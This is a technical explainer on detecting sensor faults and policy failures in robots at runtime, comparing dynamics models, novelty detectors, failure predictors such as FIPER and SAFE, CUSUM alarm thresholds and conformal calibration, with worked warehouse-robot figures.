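While the robot drives towards a shelf at 2 m/s, the measured distance should fall by 10 cm per frame. If the camera freezes, the slope and spread of the distance readings over a window of frames drop to zero. These windowed features are also suitable for detecting noise, which increases the spread, and dropouts, which make readings jump.

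A window can be very cheap to score. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, use only two features for each sensor channel over ten readings. One is the mean. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it:

k = s × exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σ (latest reading − earlier reading)²

The constants s and σ set the scale. A frozen sensor gives d = 0, so k takes its maximum value, s. But a parked robot with a working, noise-free sensor also gives d = 0. To distinguish the two, a detector has to account for whether the robot was supposed to be moving.

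A dynamics model does this. It is a neural network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action, and the monitor scores the residual, the difference between the actual reading and the predicted one. The best-known version, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), trains several networks, draws several random predictions x̂ from each, and keeps the smallest error:

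z = min ‖xₜ₊₁ − x̂ₜ₊₁‖²

Because the score is the minimum prediction error, it is high only if none of the predictions is close. If the wheels are turning at 2 m/s and the image does not change, every prediction is off by about 10 cm. The score also suits physical changes such as worn brakes or a heavy load, where each observation is normal but the robot responds to commands in an unfamiliar way.

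Ensemble disagreement also uses several models, but measures how much their M predictions differ from their own average x̄:

z = (1/M) Σₘ ‖x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ − x̄‖²

Models trained on the same data tend to disagree more where they had few examples, so a score that measures their disagreement suits situations that training rarely covered. The score doesn't use the observation that arrives next, so if the camera freezes on an ordinary image, the models will still agree about what should follow and the score will stay low.

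### Why delayed readings are hard to detect

Even the dynamics model can miss a delayed reading. Suppose a warehouse robot is approaching a person at 2 m/s when its depth images start arriving ten frames (half a second) late. The robot was 1 m further back half a second ago, so each image overstates the distance by 1 m, which is the robot's full braking distance. But each image is a real picture of the aisle, and the measured distance still shrinks by 10 cm per frame, as the model predicts, so the residual is zero except for a jump when the delay begins.

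The fault becomes detectable again only when the speed changes. After half a second of braking at 2 m/s², the wheel speed is 1 m/s lower than the delayed images imply. The distance in the images then shrinks 5 cm more per frame than the model predicts, a difference that ordinary camera noise could hide.

A direct check often detects a frozen camera better than a learned score does. If the camera stamps each image with its capture time, the monitor can subtract that from the current time to get the image's age. Two consecutive depth images that match in every pixel also suggest a freeze, because a working camera always has a little noise. The timestamp check fails if the software puts a new timestamp on an old image, and the pixel check fails if later processing makes two copies of the same image differ slightly.

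### AUROC and the false positive rate at 95% detection

Researchers usually compare anomaly scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous observation scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. If the normal observations score 1, 2 and 3 and the anomalous ones 2.5 and 4, the anomalous score is higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, so a high value doesn't mean that a monitor will raise its alarm in time.

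The false positive rate at 95% detection is the share of normal observations that a detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to flag 95% of anomalous ones. A perfect detector scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.95.

### Eight detectors and nine faults in OOD-RL-Bench

In July 2026 Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft must land by firing one of three engines, or none, at each step. Each observation is eight numbers, including position, velocity and tilt. They fitted the detectors on 30 normal episodes and tested them on 20 episodes for each of nine faults, using the same trained policy throughout. Episodes lasted 500 steps, and the fault began a third of the way through, so a detector had 334 steps to raise an alarm.

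Many anomaly scores rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so a detector can look good just by giving later steps higher scores. To prevent this, Mittag and colleagues compared each score after the fault began with the score at the same step of a matching normal episode. With this correction, the AUROC of Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, fell from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance.

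The table averages the corrected results over all nine faults. CUSUM is a detector that adds up small deviations over time.

| Detector | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% detection | Mean delay (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamics model (PEDM) | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
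| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

The dynamics model ranked best but was the slowest to raise an alarm. If one step were one camera frame of the warehouse robot, the model's average delay would be almost 14 seconds, or 27 m of driving. With time-series features, the delay would be 2.5 seconds, or about 5 m. The false positive rates are high for a working robot. At a rate of 0.378, seven or eight of the 20 normal frames in each second would exceed the threshold.

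These averages combine faults that are almost trivial to detect with faults that no detector handled well:

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Its mean delay (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise on all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
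| Sudden shift in the level and spread of readings | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| All motion scaled up | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Engine repeats an old command | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Motion scaled up gradually | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Readings several steps old | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Motion scaled up only while the main engine fires | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 334.0 |

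Time-series features detected noise, shuffled readings and dropouts within about a step. Every detector did poorly on delayed readings, where the best AUROC was 0.697, with a false positive rate of 0.846 at 95% detection.

The results also depend on how severe the faults are. The detector scored 0.927 on scaled motion when the fault made each movement 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.608 when the fault made each movement 1.15 times its normal size.

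### How the thresholds produced the delays

The delays reflect the thresholds as much as the detectors. For most detectors, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores from normal data, so a small share of normal observations would exceed it. For the dynamics model, they used the highest score among the normal transitions held out for validation. A single hard-to-predict moment, perhaps a leg touching the ground, can therefore set the threshold for the whole flight. An anomalous observation may score well above its normal counterpart, which raises the AUROC, and still fall below that threshold.

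Episodes without an alarm count as a delay of 334 steps, so the 334.0 in the last row means the dynamics model almost never raised an alarm for that fault, even though it ranked best on it.

A short delay can be just as misleading. A detector that outputs random numbers, with a threshold that 1% of them exceed, would raise an alarm within 100 steps of any fault on average, without detecting anything. That is earlier than every detector in the first table except time-series features. Time-series features raised the fastest alarms for delayed readings, after 72.6 steps on average, but their AUROC on that fault was 0.533, so many of those alarms would probably have occurred without the fault. A developer comparing delays should first set every detector to the same false alarm rate.

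Time-series features look like the better choice for scaled motion. They took 26.9 steps, compared with 297.3 for the dynamics model, and their AUROC of 0.899 was almost as high.

### Beyond one simulated task

Results from LunarLander don't establish how well these detectors would work on camera images, or whether they would rank the same with another policy. Mittag and colleagues also added the five observation faults to recorded flights, so the lander never acted on a false reading. A real robot would, which could quickly take it somewhere unusual. The fault might then be easier to detect, though possibly only once the robot was already in danger.

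A larger study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten policies per task. Every alarm threshold was set at the 95th percentile of normal scores, except for one detector that used the highest total in each normal episode. The dynamics model had an average AUROC of 0.917 and time-series features 0.898, but the order changed from task to task. On LunarLander, time-series features scored 0.913 and the dynamics model 0.885. On Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, time-series features scored only 0.698, while the dynamics model scored 0.904.

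These averages cover only four faults: noise, dropouts, shifted readings and a stuck actuator. Before running any detector, Mittag and colleagues checked whether making each fault more severe steadily increased its effect, and only those four passed in all six tasks. Delayed readings failed in four tasks because a longer delay sometimes changed the readings less. One likely reason is that a walking robot repeats its movements, so a reading from exactly one stride ago looks much like the current one. The larger study therefore provides little evidence about the faults that were hardest in the original benchmark.

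Its best detector, ACTI, scored 0.958. ACTI compares how probable a transition is forwards, given the action, with how probable it is in reverse. A simpler version that used only the forward probability did about as well, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it. Much of the benefit came from averaging the score over the last 20 steps, which added 0.040 to the AUROC at medium severity. ACTI also compares each score with the normal score for that step of the episode. This works for a task that always starts the same way, but a warehouse robot on a long shift has no equivalent step number.

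Dynamics models are also weak at detecting sensor noise that drifts slowly. Aljaafari and colleagues added noise in which each value depends on one or two earlier ones, so the error changes little from one step to the next. On Cartpole, a simulated balancing task, PEDM scored between 0.51 and 0.62, while their two-feature detector scored between 0.84 and 0.96. Their detector also trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM. PEDM was far better at detecting severe changes to the actions of a simulated robot arm, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for the two-feature detector. However, these tests compared later steps with earlier steps of the same episode, so a natural rise in anomaly scores over the episode may have inflated some of the figures.

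### Novelty and danger

A novelty detector can react strongly to a harmless change, like the glossy new floor, and may barely react to a dangerous fault. Suppose the warehouse monitor scores readings by their squared Mahalanobis distance on two uncorrelated features, the brightness of the floor and the distance to the nearest person's zone. A new floor colour puts the brightness six standard deviations from its mean, which adds 36 to the score. A miscalibrated camera overstates the distance to the zone by 0.3 m. If that distance has a standard deviation of 1.5 m, the error adds only 0.04 to the score of an otherwise average reading. Yet the same error makes a robot that brakes at the last permitted moment enter the zone at 1.1 m/s.

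A policy can also fail on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic sign detector that never learned to recognize one particular sign because its developers chose the training settings with the best overall accuracy. Comparing an image of that sign with the training data would not reveal the failure.

Novelty can be a poor predictor of failure, as experiments on robot arms show. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) used five novelty detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, to predict when π0.5, a widely used robot-control model, would fail at its task. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.54 and 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measured how often detectors raised no alarm during successful runs, in scenes that sometimes contained harmless new objects, such as fruit or a pan in the background.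 Two novelty detectors raised no alarm in 58% and 54% of these runs, compared with 81% for a score based on the policy's own uncertainty.

### FIPER combines novelty with uncertainty about actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a system that requires two warning signs before it raises an alarm. FIPER is designed for policies that learn from human demonstrations and generate short plans with some randomness, so the same image can lead to different plans.

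The first sign is a novel observation. FIPER passes the policy's internal encoding of the camera image, o, to two neural networks. One network, g, has random weights that never change. The developer trains the other, f, to reproduce the output of g on observations from successful runs. On unfamiliar observations f has had no such training, so the two outputs differ:

z = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

The second sign is uncertainty about what to do. FIPER generates a batch of plans for the same observation and sorts the planned positions at each future step into bins. It measures their spread across the bins using entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of plans in a bin, and sums the entropy over all steps.

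Entropy works better than variance here because a robot can have several good options. If a pallet blocks the aisle, five of ten plans might pass it 1 m to the left and five 1 m to the right. The variance is 1 m², but the entropy is only 1 bit because the plans fall into two equal groups. If the ten plans are spread evenly from left to right, most of them hit the pallet, yet the variance falls to 0.41 m² while the entropy rises to 3.3 bits.

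FIPER sums each of its two scores over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds using 10 to 50 successful runs per task and no failed runs. They tested the system on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. On average, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best existing method, and flagged failures after 30% of the maximum episode length.

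The method's lead comes from the real tasks, where its balanced accuracy was 0.85 and 0.96. On each simulated task, at least one simpler method matched or slightly beat it. Römer and colleagues chose the window lengths and threshold type that worked best on these same five tasks, so the figures may somewhat overstate its accuracy on a new task.

Requiring both signs makes a large difference to false alarms:

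| Alarm rule | Failures flagged | Successes passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both scores exceed their thresholds | 91% | 65% |
| Either score exceeds its threshold | 100% | 5% |
| Either score, with a more conservative threshold | 93% | 43% |

Even if FIPER stopped the robot only when both scores were high, it would interrupt about one in three successful runs. When a failure could injure somebody, Römer and colleagues suggest letting either high score trigger a stop, because this catches more failures and catches them earlier. But only 5% of successful runs would then finish uninterrupted, so the robot would stop in almost every run.

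The combined rule can also miss sensor faults. A frozen image of an empty aisle is not novel, and the policy may respond to it with ten nearly identical plans to drive ahead. Both scores could then stay low while the robot approaches a person. FIPER therefore cannot replace a dynamics model or a check on timestamps. Running it alongside them could also help to choose a fallback. A large residual suggests that the camera is wrong and the robot should stop without relying on it. If the residuals are normal and FIPER raises an alarm, the camera is probably still good enough to look for a safe place to stop.

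A policy can also be confidently wrong with perfect sensors, for example by placing an object neatly in the wrong location. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) separates this from erratic behaviour. A monitor should catch erratic movements as quickly as possible because the robot may knock things over, but it needs more time to establish that a steady robot is making no progress. The paper proposes running a separate detector for each type of failure.

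### Predicting failure from the policy's internal state

If developers can collect failed runs, they can train a detector to recognise them. *SAFE* (2025) does this for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The method is based on the observation that when a model was failing, its internal features tended to fall in the same region, even across tasks with different objects and instructions.

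SAFE feeds the features e from the model's last layer to a small network h, which has one or two layers. In one version, the failure score is a running total:

sₜ = Σ σ(h(e)), summed over all steps up to t

The function σ squeezes each output to between 0 and 1. Training pushes the total up in failed runs and down in successful ones. The developer only has to label whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. A second version replaces the running total with a recurrent network (an LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next. Either version adds less than a millisecond of computation per step.

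The tests covered three robot models on simulated household and tabletop tasks. The table gives the average AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones, on tasks used to train the detector and on held-out tasks. The novelty detectors had access to failed runs too, and scored each observation by how much closer it was to the failures than to the successes.

| Detector | Training tasks | New tasks |
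| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE, running total | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours (cosine) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| logpZO, a learned density score | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Random network distillation, as in FIPER | 0.75 | 0.66 |

On familiar tasks SAFE has almost no advantage over a nearest-neighbour distance. Its advantage is that it loses less accuracy on new tasks.

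A running total could score well simply because failed runs often last longer. The robot keeps trying until time runs out, and a longer run adds up to a higher total. Römer and colleagues found that another cumulative score recognised failures mainly by their length, and therefore very late. The recurrent version of SAFE scores nearly as well without adding up its outputs, so length probably explains little of the running total's score. In the simulations, SAFE could also flag many failures early in the run, sometimes before a human annotator would have said anything was wrong.

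### How failure predictors behave under shift

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE under changes other than new tasks, namely clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. Its proposed remedy is to vary the training conditions on purpose by adding distracting objects to scenes, changing backgrounds and paraphrasing instructions, and to run the robot again under each new condition. SAFECAST uses these extra runs both to train the failure detector and to set its threshold.

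The table gives F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures flagged. Each score is an average over nine thresholds, intended to produce false alarms in 10% to 90% of successful runs.

| Robot model and setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
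| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every row, but on the real robot with π0, both have a lower F1 than a detector that always predicts failure. Most of those runs failed, so constant alarms produce a high F1, even though they would make the robot useless. For the same robot, a measure that doesn't reward constant alarms rose from 0.26 with SAFE to 0.38 with SAFECAST. This measure is the area under a curve drawn from only the nine settings, so it isn't comparable with the AUROCs reported for SAFE, and a value below 0.5 doesn't mean the detector is worse than guessing.

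The π0 detector had only 23 successful and 53 failed real-robot runs to learn from, including the varied ones. Training the detector in simulation and using real runs only to set the threshold worked better than using real runs for both. Rajaprakash and colleagues caution that performance may still drop under changes that the extra runs did not include.

The more recent *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tries to make alarms easier to interpret. It breaks a model's internal state into many features, few of which are active at any time, and keeps those that reliably match a concept such as "gripper near bowl". Its monitor, MIND, raises an alarm when these features depart from their pattern in successful runs, and reports which ones changed most. For example, if the feature for closing the gripper is active but the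 one for being near the bowl is not, the policy is about to close the gripper too early. On π0.5, monitoring these features gave an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for monitoring the full internal state, and half as many false alarms.

All the methods in this group learn from failed runs, which is a practical drawback for the warehouse robot because the failures that matter most are those in which it drives into somebody's protective zone. A developer would have to stage these in simulation or with dummies, and the detector's performance would then depend on how closely the staged failures resembled real ones.

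## Setting the alarm threshold to balance delay and false alarms

Judging a detector's false-alarm rate per reading requires knowing how many readings it checks. The warehouse robot takes 20 readings a second, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal readings would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average, or 5,760 times in an eight-hour shift. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets its rate at 0.1%, which gives one false alarm about every three hours when readings arrive ten seconds apart. On the robot, the same rate would give one every 50 seconds.

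Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose the anomaly score of a normal reading follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A shift contains 576,000 readings, so to allow one false alarm per shift, the designer must set the threshold 4.64 standard deviations above the mean. If a fault raises the average score by one standard deviation, each reading has only a 0.014% chance of exceeding the threshold. The alarm then takes about 7,300 readings, which is six minutes or more than 700 m of driving.

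This detector is slow because it tests each reading separately. A single reading one standard deviation too high is weak evidence of a fault, but an average that high over 30 readings is very strong evidence.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954 to make use of past readings. It requires two probability densities: f₀(x), which describes how likely a reading x is in normal operation, and f₁(x), which describes how likely it is during the fault. Each reading contributes its log-likelihood ratio:

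ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x))

A reading that is three times as likely during the fault adds log 3, or 1.1. A reading that is three times as likely in normal operation subtracts 1.1. CUSUM keeps a running total W and never lets it fall below zero:

W = max(0, previous W + ℓ(x)), with an alarm when W ≥ h

Without the floor at zero, hours of normal readings would push the total far below zero, and a fault would have to make up that deficit before triggering an alarm.

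For an upward shift of one standard deviation in the mean of a normal distribution, the formula simplifies to ℓ(x) = x − 0.5. If the robot's next five scores are 0.3, −0.8, 1.6, 1.1 and 0.9, W takes the values 0, 0, 1.1, 1.7 and 2.1.

The delay depends on how quickly W climbs once the fault has started. Its average gain per reading is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is the average of ℓ(x) over readings taken during the fault:

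D = ∫ f₁(x) log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) dx

D is zero if the fault leaves the readings unchanged, and grows as normal and anomalous readings become easier to tell apart. If the fault shifts a bell curve by k standard deviations, D = k²/2. Starting from zero, W takes about h/D readings to reach the threshold h.

The mean time between false alarms is at least e^h readings. A related statistic in the survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, gives a short proof. Define R, starting at zero, by

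R = (1 + previous R) × f₁(x)/f₀(x)

In normal operation the ratio f₁/f₀ averages exactly 1, because ∫ f₀ × (f₁/f₀) dx = ∫ f₁ dx = 1. So R grows by 1 per reading on average, and its average value at a false alarm equals the average number of readings taken by then. R is the sum of the likelihood ratios for every possible starting time of the fault, while CUSUM uses only the largest. R is therefore at least e^h when W reaches h, so the average number of readings before a false alarm is at least e^h.

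Raising the threshold h increases the detection delay linearly but the time between false alarms exponentially. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become rare, CUSUM's worst-case average delay approaches the shortest any detector can achieve under the same assumptions, and George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts. In the worst case, the fault starts at the time, and after the sequence of normal readings, that make detection slowest.

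CUSUM's optimality assumes that readings are independent and that the designer knows both densities. It concerns only how evidence is added up, so it doesn't help when the score contains little evidence, and CUSUM ranked last by AUROC in OOD-RL-Bench. Detection also slows when the fault is smaller than the one the designer planned for. If the robot's CUSUM is set for a change of one standard deviation and the actual change is half that, ℓ(x) averages zero and W no longer climbs steadily. With one false alarm allowed per shift, the alarm would take about 200 readings, or 20 m.

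Xie and colleagues describe two ways to handle an unknown fault. The detector can use whichever f₁ best fits the recent readings, or a weighted average over many candidates. Both generally require reprocessing past readings at every step, so designers often limit the calculation to a recent window. Running a few CUSUMs side by side, each set for a different size of fault, takes less computation. With three CUSUMs, h must be higher by log 3, or about 1.1, to keep the total number of false alarms the same, which adds about two readings of delay for a one-standard-deviation shift.

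### From readings to metres

One false alarm per shift requires e^h = 576,000, so h is about 13.3. A fault that shifts the score by one standard deviation has D = 0.5 and takes about 27 readings (1.3 seconds) to detect, during which the robot travels 2.7 m. If switching to the fallback takes 0.1 s, the robot travels another 0.2 m, and braking takes 1 m, so it stops 3.9 m from where the fault began. A two-standard-deviation shift has D = 2 and takes about 7 readings to detect, or 0.7 m of travel, for a total of 1.9 m.

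| At most one false alarm per | h | Delay, one-s.d. fault | Total distance | Delay, two-s.d. fault | Total distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minute | 7.1 | 0.7 s | 2.6 m | 0.2 s | 1.6 m |
| Hour | 11.2 | 1.1 s | 3.4 m | 0.3 s | 1.8 m |
| Eight-hour shift | 13.3 | 1.3 s | 3.9 m | 0.3 s | 1.9 m |
| 100 shifts | 17.9 | 1.8 s | 4.8 m | 0.4 s | 2.1 m |

Accepting a false alarm every hour instead of every work shift shortens the delay by only 0.2 seconds, or about 0.4 m of travel. A better score or a lower speed helps far more. Doubling the amount by which a fault shifts the score cuts the delay to a quarter. At 1 m/s, the robot covers half the distance during the delay and needs only 0.25 m to brake, so its total distance for the smaller fault falls from 3.9 m to 1.7 m. Lowering the threshold enough to achieve that at full speed would cause a false alarm every few seconds.

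The delays in the table are averages. For the smaller fault with one false alarm per shift, the standard deviation of the delay is about ten readings, and roughly one alarm in 20 would take more than 45 readings, or 4.5 m of travel. A robot that keeps just enough room for the average delay will often stop too late. Fallback-Safe MPC makes no allowance for delay, so a designer who uses it with CUSUM has to add this distance to the margins.

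The false alarm figures, by contrast, underestimate the average interval between false alarms, because e^h is a lower bound. In the one-standard-deviation example, the true interval is about six times as long. A designer who finds this by simulating normal readings could lower h by 1.8 and raise the alarm about four readings earlier.

### Correlated camera frames

Successive camera frames show nearly the same scene, so their errors are rarely independent. If a reflection confuses the depth camera in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Each frame adds to W as if it were new evidence, even though much of it repeats the previous frame.

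Suppose the correlation between neighbouring frames is ρ = 0.5 and halves with each further frame. The sum of many readings then has (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 3 times the variance assumed in the formula, so the time between false alarms grows like e^(h/3) instead of e^h. With h = 13.3, the robot would raise a false alarm about once a minute, when the designer expected at most one per shift.

*The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* (1996) found the same pattern for a variant of CUSUM: false alarms became more frequent as positive correlation increased. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, note that many earlier studies have shown that charts designed for independent readings can give misleading results on correlated ones.

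One correction is to compare each reading with what the previous one predicts. If x is the current score and x₋₁ the one before, the difference x − ρx₋₁ contains only new information, and CUSUM can use it in place of x. This restores the false alarm formula but slows detection. A persistent shift of one standard deviation is harder to detect in the differences because part of it also appears in x₋₁ and cancels. D falls from 0.5 to 0.17, and the delay rises from 27 readings to 80, which is 4 seconds or 8 m. Keeping the original scores and tripling h instead would also give a delay of 80 readings.

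A faster camera would not help. At 40 frames a second, the robot would have twice as many readings, but neighbouring readings would have a correlation of 0.71. With h adjusted for the larger number of readings, the average delay would still be about 4 seconds.

Anomaly scores from consecutive frames are also correlated when a robot drives past something unusual. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a normal simulated drive in which the autoencoder reconstructed a speed limit sign poorly, which raised the anomaly score until the car had passed the sign. A detector that treated those frames as independent would have counted the one sign many times as evidence of an anomaly.

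### How many alarms are real

Suppose a real anomaly occurs once every 100 hours, and the monitor catches every one but also raises a false alarm every eight hours. In 800 hours it raises 8 real alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are real. If real anomalies occurred once every 1,000 hours, less than 1% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

The low percentage doesn't by itself mean that the threshold is too low, because preventing an injury may justify twelve needless stops. The designer also needs to know how many more needless stops a slightly earlier warning would add. To raise the alarm one reading sooner for a one-standard-deviation fault, the designer lowers h by 0.5, which multiplies the number of false alarms by e^0.5, or 1.65. If the starting rate is one false alarm per shift, this gains 10 cm but adds about 8 needless stops for every real anomaly. If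 the starting rate is one an hour, the same 10 cm adds 65.

The most visible effect of a needless stop is lost work. If an employee takes two minutes to check and restart the robot, one false alarm per shift wastes 0.4% of its working time, and one an hour wastes 3.3%. In a fleet of 50 robots, one false alarm per robot per shift means somebody has to check and restart a robot about every ten minutes.

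The fallback can also cause harm. A robot that brakes hard may drop its load or be struck by a truck behind it. Suppose one emergency stop in 100,000 injures someone. If the fleet of 50 robots works three shifts a day, it makes about 55,000 needless stops a year, which would injure someone about every two years even if no sensor failed. The designer has to subtract these injuries from the ones the monitor prevents.

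Frequent false alarms also change how people respond. An employee who has found nothing wrong after the last dozen alarms may restart the robot without looking, or persuade a manager to raise the threshold. Cai and Koutsoukos warn that an oversensitive detector can prevent a system from operating. Developers sometimes respond by weakening the safety function, as Uber did when it suppressed emergency braking in its test cars to avoid reacting to false alarms. A false alarm rate that seems acceptable in theory can therefore leave a robot without a working monitor.

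### Conformal calibration

CUSUM's formulas require the densities before and after the change, f₀ and f₁, but an autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't follow a standard distribution. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), people usually choose alarm thresholds by hand. Conformal calibration instead sets the threshold from the ranked scores recorded during normal operation.

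Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, use it to monitor agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their detector looks for transitions, meaning steps from one state to the next, that would have been unlikely in training. It works as follows:

1. Five autoencoders learn what transitions look like in the training environment. Each rebuilds the new state, using the previous state as an extra input. (This variant is a conditional variational autoencoder.)
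2. The trained agent runs for another M steps in the same environment. At every step, the developer records the five reconstruction errors, which gives 5M errors in all.
3. The developer sorts these errors from smallest to largest.
4. The developer chooses a number δ between 0 and 1 and uses the error at position δ × 5M as the threshold.
5. At work, the detector calculates five errors for each new transition, and raises an alarm only if none of them is below the threshold.

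With M = 2,000 there are 10,000 errors. If δ is 0.99, the threshold is the 9,900th smallest, and only about 1% of normal errors exceed it. The conformal guarantee assumes that a new normal observation is exchangeable with the calibration observations, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Its error is then equally likely to land at any position in the ranking, so it has about a 1% chance of landing in the top 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

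Prashant and colleagues instead use the ranking to guarantee a detection rate of at least 1 − δ. For a rate of 95%, they set δ = 0.05, which puts the threshold at the 500th smallest of the 10,000 errors. If anomalous transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones, at least 95% of their errors will exceed the threshold. But 95% of normal errors will exceed it too. A detector that ignored its input and raised an alarm at random in 95% of steps would meet the same guarantee.

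They acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate, so they require five networks to agree before raising an alarm. But even if the five networks' errors were independent, all of them would still exceed the threshold in 77% of normal transitions. Requiring agreement also weakens the detection guarantee. Each network may miss 5% of anomalies, and if they miss different ones, all five could flag as few as 75%.

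The detector performed fairly well on altered versions of four simulated tasks, with changes such as different gravity or randomly disturbed actions. Its average AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81. It beat the dynamics model PEDM on all four tasks, although a detector based on time-series features was better at detecting disturbed actions in three of them. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so these results don't test the guarantee. Prashant and colleagues also report that comparing states two steps apart made detection more accurate but slower.

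For most robots, the false-alarm guarantee with δ close to 1 is more useful, but it does not cover how many faults the detector will catch. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that the guarantee is a property of the calibration procedure, not of the detector.

### Calibrating on whole runs

A guaranteed false-alarm rate of 1% per reading would still stop the warehouse robot every five seconds. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* avoids both this problem and that of correlated readings by calibrating on whole runs, and Römer and colleagues describe a similar method for FIPER. The simplest version records the highest score in each normal run and sets the threshold from those maxima. The guarantee then limits the chance of any false alarm during a new normal run. Readings within a run can be correlated to any degree, provided that the runs are independent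 of each other and come from the same conditions.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates on 19 successful runs with a permitted false alarm rate of 5%. It sets the threshold at the highest score in any of those runs. A twentieth successful run has a one in 20 chance, or 5%, of exceeding it.

For the warehouse robot, a run could be a shift. Nineteen recorded shifts without an anomaly (152 hours) are enough to limit false alarms to one shift in 20. Limiting them to one shift in 100 requires 99 such shifts (792 hours). The designer can also record the highest value that W reached in each shift and use these maxima to set h. The false alarm rate then no longer depends on the frames being independent or f₀ being correct, though the delay still depends on how well f₁ matches the fault.

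The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that a developer might have recorded. A set that happens to contain no difficult moments produces a threshold that is too low. About one in ten developers who follow this method will end up with an actual false alarm rate above 11%, and only recording more runs will narrow the range of possible rates.

Cai and Koutsoukos accumulated conformal scores over time in simulated emergency braking. A car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h while a neural network estimated the distance from camera images 20 times a second. In 92 of the 200 test drives, rain became heavier than anything in the training data. In one of those drives, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 m and the car crashed.

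For every frame, their autoencoder produced several slightly different reconstructions. Each reconstruction's p-value was the share of 2,040 calibration images with a reconstruction error at least as large. The detector combined the p-values into a number that grows when many of them are small, and fed its logarithm into a CUSUM-style total. This total is not built from the true f₀ and f₁, so the e^h formula does not apply, and they chose the thresholds by experiment.

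| Detector | Threshold | False alarms | Average delay (frames) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five reconstructions per frame, with running total | 42 | 2 of 108 drives | 17.9 |
| Five reconstructions per frame, with running total | 49 | 0 of 108 drives | 19.8 |
| Second network, window of 5 frames | 9 | 1 of 108 drives | 20.9 |
| Second network, window of 20 frames | 17 | 0 of 108 drives | 13.3 |

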